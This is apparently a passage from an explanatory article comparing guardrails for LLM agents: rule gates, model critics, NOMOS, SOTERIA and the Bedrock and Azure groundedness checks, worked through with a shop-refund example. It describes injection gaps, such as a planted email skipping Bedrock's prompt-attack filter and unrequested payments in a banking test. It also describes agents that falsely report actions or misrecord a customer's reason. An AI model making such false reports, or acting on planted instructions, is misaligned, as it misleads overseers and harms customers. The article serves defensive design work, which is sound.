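In one failure that passed every check, an agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a certain continent. Its second lookup returned the wrong person, and in the third it treated that person as a region and returned James Cook. Each answer passed because it was of an acceptable type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. Scoring each step for groundedness would probably have missed the error too, because the error lay in how the steps fitted together. Afoud and Wu propose a gate that compares the type of each result with what the next step needs, but they haven't built it.

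The judges had few errors to catch in this pilot because the small model rarely got far enough to give a fluent but wrong answer. In informal runs with larger models, the answer judge rejected some answers that had passed every gate, for example because the evidence was about a different person or place. An entailment check is worth running to catch errors of this kind.

### A critic with limited powers

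*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a harness for in-car assistants, which is a program around the model that reviews each draft before the assistant acts. A language model first translates the written policy into rules, some of which a program can execute. One rule requires the car to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program calculates that the first two must close and gives the agent the exact calls to add. It applies the rule to the state the car would be in after the draft's actions, so it also catches a draft that would open the windows itself.

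Twenty-five deterministic gates surround this. One rejects any identifier that no earlier tool result contained, and another rejects "I have closed all windows" if no tool call closed them. Definite violations go straight back to the agent. A model critic reviews only the doubtful, "advisory" findings. It can confirm or discard them, but it can't add its own or overrule a definite one. The paper argues that a bad verdict from the critic can therefore only cause an advisory finding to be missed. The critic could also confirm a mistaken finding and cause a needless revision, but the damage is still limited.

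On 30 benchmark tasks with three attempts each, the harness succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, a difference of one task. The gap was larger for tasks solved at least once, at 80.0% for the harness and 66.7% for the baseline. The harness used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. The gates use no tokens, so most of the extra computation presumably comes from the critic and the repeated drafting.

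The weakest results were on ambiguous requests, where only 40% of tasks succeeded all three times. Code can check that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. The gates also flag nothing where no rule covers the task. In the published algorithm, a draft that still has definite violations after the allowed rounds is revised once more and then sent without another check.

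### Compiling a policy into gates

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also translates a written policy into rules, but it checks the rules themselves before using them. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules each time. A program then repairs or rejects rules that couldn't work, and keeps those that a majority of the readings produced. For an airline policy, this process reduced 79 candidates to 10 rules.

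The repairs matter because a gate enforces a bad rule exactly as written. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the lookups needed to authenticate them. When the team switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

At run time, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has approved a charge. With the gate, violations among calls that altered a record fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a hand-written set of rules separate from the gate's. These rates use a strict reading in which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes,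 the rates are 36.8% and 13.6% without the gate, and 2.6% and 5.3% with it.

The same team built a model verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change. The table compares this verifier with the gate on 50 airline tasks, each attempted five times.

| Set-up | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved on all five attempts | Average time per conversation | Verifier calls in 250 conversations |
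|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s | 0 |
| Compiled gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s | 0 |
| Model verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s | 347 |

Neither difference in task success between the gate and the verifier is statistically significant, but 50 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. The gate is clearly cheaper. When the team replaced the verifier's model with one that could run locally, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts fell to 16.0%, so the verifier's results depend heavily on the model it uses.

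In a second test, Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 airline and retail calls. Four times, it wrongly found that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The refund agent makes the opposite mistake. Having code compare the times would prevent both errors. The judge and the hand-written rules disagreed on 77 calls. The judge had the facts wrong in 30 of these, and the rules had missed something in 3. Nearly all the others were disagreements over how to read the confirmation clause.

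Compiled gates can still fail in other ways. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 fell under two clauses missing from the compiled rules, one of which limits where a refund may go. The airline gate also refused some cabin upgrades that the policy allows. In a banking test with planted instructions, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent an unrequested payment to somebody already in the account's history, which the rules permit. The gate can also block many legitimate actions if the agent has to act on names or addresses it finds by reading. In the worst test suite, it reduced ordinary task success by 76 percentage points.

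### Checking the plan before the first call

A gate that checks one call at a time may act too late, after earlier calls have left the agent with no good way forward. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes its whole plan in a restricted programming language. The automated prover Dafny then checks whether every call meets its tool's conditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight correctly checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old but does not check whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects the plan before the agent makes any calls.

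Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA had no policy violations, while the best alternative avoided them in 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, versus 56.0% for the best alternative. It cost about $0.80 per task, up from $0.32 with no guardrail. On long file and document tasks, SOTERIA was cheaper than using no guardrail, but the same model completed only 18.6% of them. With no guardrail, the model completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

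The perfect record comes mainly from a second component, a monitor that checks each call at run time. In a test on airline tasks without the monitor, 20% of tasks with one model and 42% with another still had violations despite verified plans, because some plans were only partly verified and the agent didn't always follow them. The monitor also enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a score of 100% is close to automatic and is not evidence that the rules capture the policy. People had to check the rules by hand, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

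One of SOTERIA's rules requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, which stops the agent from inventing an amount. The rule wouldn't necessarily stop a refund of twice the fare, since that figure also derives from the lookup. The proofs also depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

The systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about all such translations. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8 to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning. Runtime checks could block up to 94% of unsafe actions, but Dantas and colleagues note that in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. NOMOS and SOTERIA did far better, perhaps because NOMOS identifies the clause the agent broke and SOTERIA provides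 another route. But Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, and these results come from a few customer-service simulations.

### What the commercial checks compare

Amazon Bedrock's check scores a response for grounding in a source and for relevance to the user's question. For responses that include reasoning, which need the newer Standard tier, AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 on both scores. If a developer creates or updates a guardrail without naming a tier, it gets the stricter Classic one. The two tiers score the same text differently, so an unrelated update could change which responses a threshold of 0.7 blocks.

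Bedrock's grounding check covers only the model's output, and a response can have at most 5,000 characters. A long agent trace would have to be checked in pieces, which could separate a conclusion from its premises. By default, Bedrock's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, skip any text that the developer has marked only as a grounding source. A customer's email with a planted instruction could then serve as trusted evidence without going through the prompt-attack filter. The developer can prevent this by adding a second label to the text.

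Azure groundedness detection supports summaries and question answering in English, and Microsoft tells customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. In a 2024 post, Microsoft described the detector as a language model fine-tuned for NLI. Microsoft says it returns a yes-or-no flag, the unsupported passages, and the share of the text that is unsupported, from 0 to 1. A threshold on that share has the same weakness as a threshold on an average, because one decisive error may be only a small part of the text.

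As of mid-2026, agents built on Microsoft's Foundry platform can't use this groundedness check. According to Microsoft, a developer can add it to an agent's guardrail, but it has no effect there. An agent's own guardrail also replaces its model's guardrail entirely. A company could therefore easily believe that the check was on when it wasn't.

For agents that take consequential actions, Microsoft recommends a different control, task adherence. It checks for tool calls that don't match what the user wanted, and Microsoft suggests using the result to decide whether to block the call or pass it to a person. This should help if an agent cancels an order when the customer only asked about it. It is less likely to stop a late refund, because the customer asked for the refund.

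### The refund, checked three ways

Suppose the shop places three checks before the payment function. A date calculation finds the number of days between the two dates in the order record. A policy rule allows a refund only if that gap is at most 30 days. An entailment metric scores each step of the trace against the record, the policy and the customer's message.

The calculation gives 33 days, which shows that step 3 is wrong. The policy rule then blocks the refund if it uses the calculated figure. If it uses the figure from the trace instead, it compares 28 with 30 and allows the refund. NOMOS avoids this mistake by keeping the agent's own statements out of the facts the gate uses.

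The entailment score is the least reliable of the three here. A small NLI model would probably reject both 28 and 33, and a language-model judge that can do the subtraction costs much more to run than a line of code.

Now suppose the policy also accepts faulty goods for 90 days, and the agent makes a different error when it records the reason for the return. The customer writes that the kettle is the wrong colour, but the agent enters "faulty", so a refund at 33 days satisfies the rule. Of the three checks, only the entailment score takes the customer's message as input, so only it could detect the error.

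| Error | Date calculation | Policy rule | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent counts 28 days instead of 33 | Catches it | Catches it if it uses the calculated gap | May flag it, but may flag 33 too |
| Agent copies the delivery date as 13 March | Catches it, since it reads the record | Catches it if it uses the calculated gap | Probably catches it |
| Agent enters "faulty" when the customer said "wrong colour" | Misses it | Misses it if it trusts the agent's entry | Probably catches it |
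| Agent sends the money to the wrong card | Misses it | Catches it only if the shop wrote a rule for this | Catches it only if the trace states the card and a source contradicts it |
| The order record has the wrong delivery date | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the customer's message gives the right date |

### A score that can stop a payment but not approve one

The main reason to keep an entailment score is to catch errors like the false "faulty" entry. Customers describe their problems in too many ways for a shop to write a rule for each. A small checker can process every message with little compute and mark unsupported claims. An employee then has to compare one sentence with one email, which is much quicker than reading the whole trace. The error may have started before the marked sentence, so the employee should still be able to see the full trace.

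The danger comes when a high score replaces a check. Suppose staff review every refund above €200, and the shop decides to exempt those that score above 0.9. Any large refund with a convincing but false reason then goes out without review. If the score can only add reviews, its mistakes do less harm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed error leaves the shop no worse off than without the score, as long as staff don't become less careful with refunds that passed.

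A score used only to add reviews never reduces the workload, so a shop with too few staff will want some refunds to skip review. The refund amount and the results of the deterministic checks are better grounds for choosing those refunds than a high entailment score, and staff can still check a random sample of them. On staff screens, "No unsupported statements found" describes a pass more accurately than "verified", and is less likely to persuade a busy employee that somebody has checked the customer's eligibility.

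Before the score affects any payments, the shop can run it in the background. Bedrock has a setting that reports the result without blocking the response, so the shop could compare the flags with its staff's decisions. Some flags will probably follow a pattern, and the shop can then apply Afoud and Wu's advice to turn repeated catches into gates. If the agent often enters reasons that customers never gave, the shop can make it attach the customer's exact words, and a few lines of code can check that those words appear in the message. A person or a model still has to decide whether "it doesn't look like the photo" means that the kettle is faulty.
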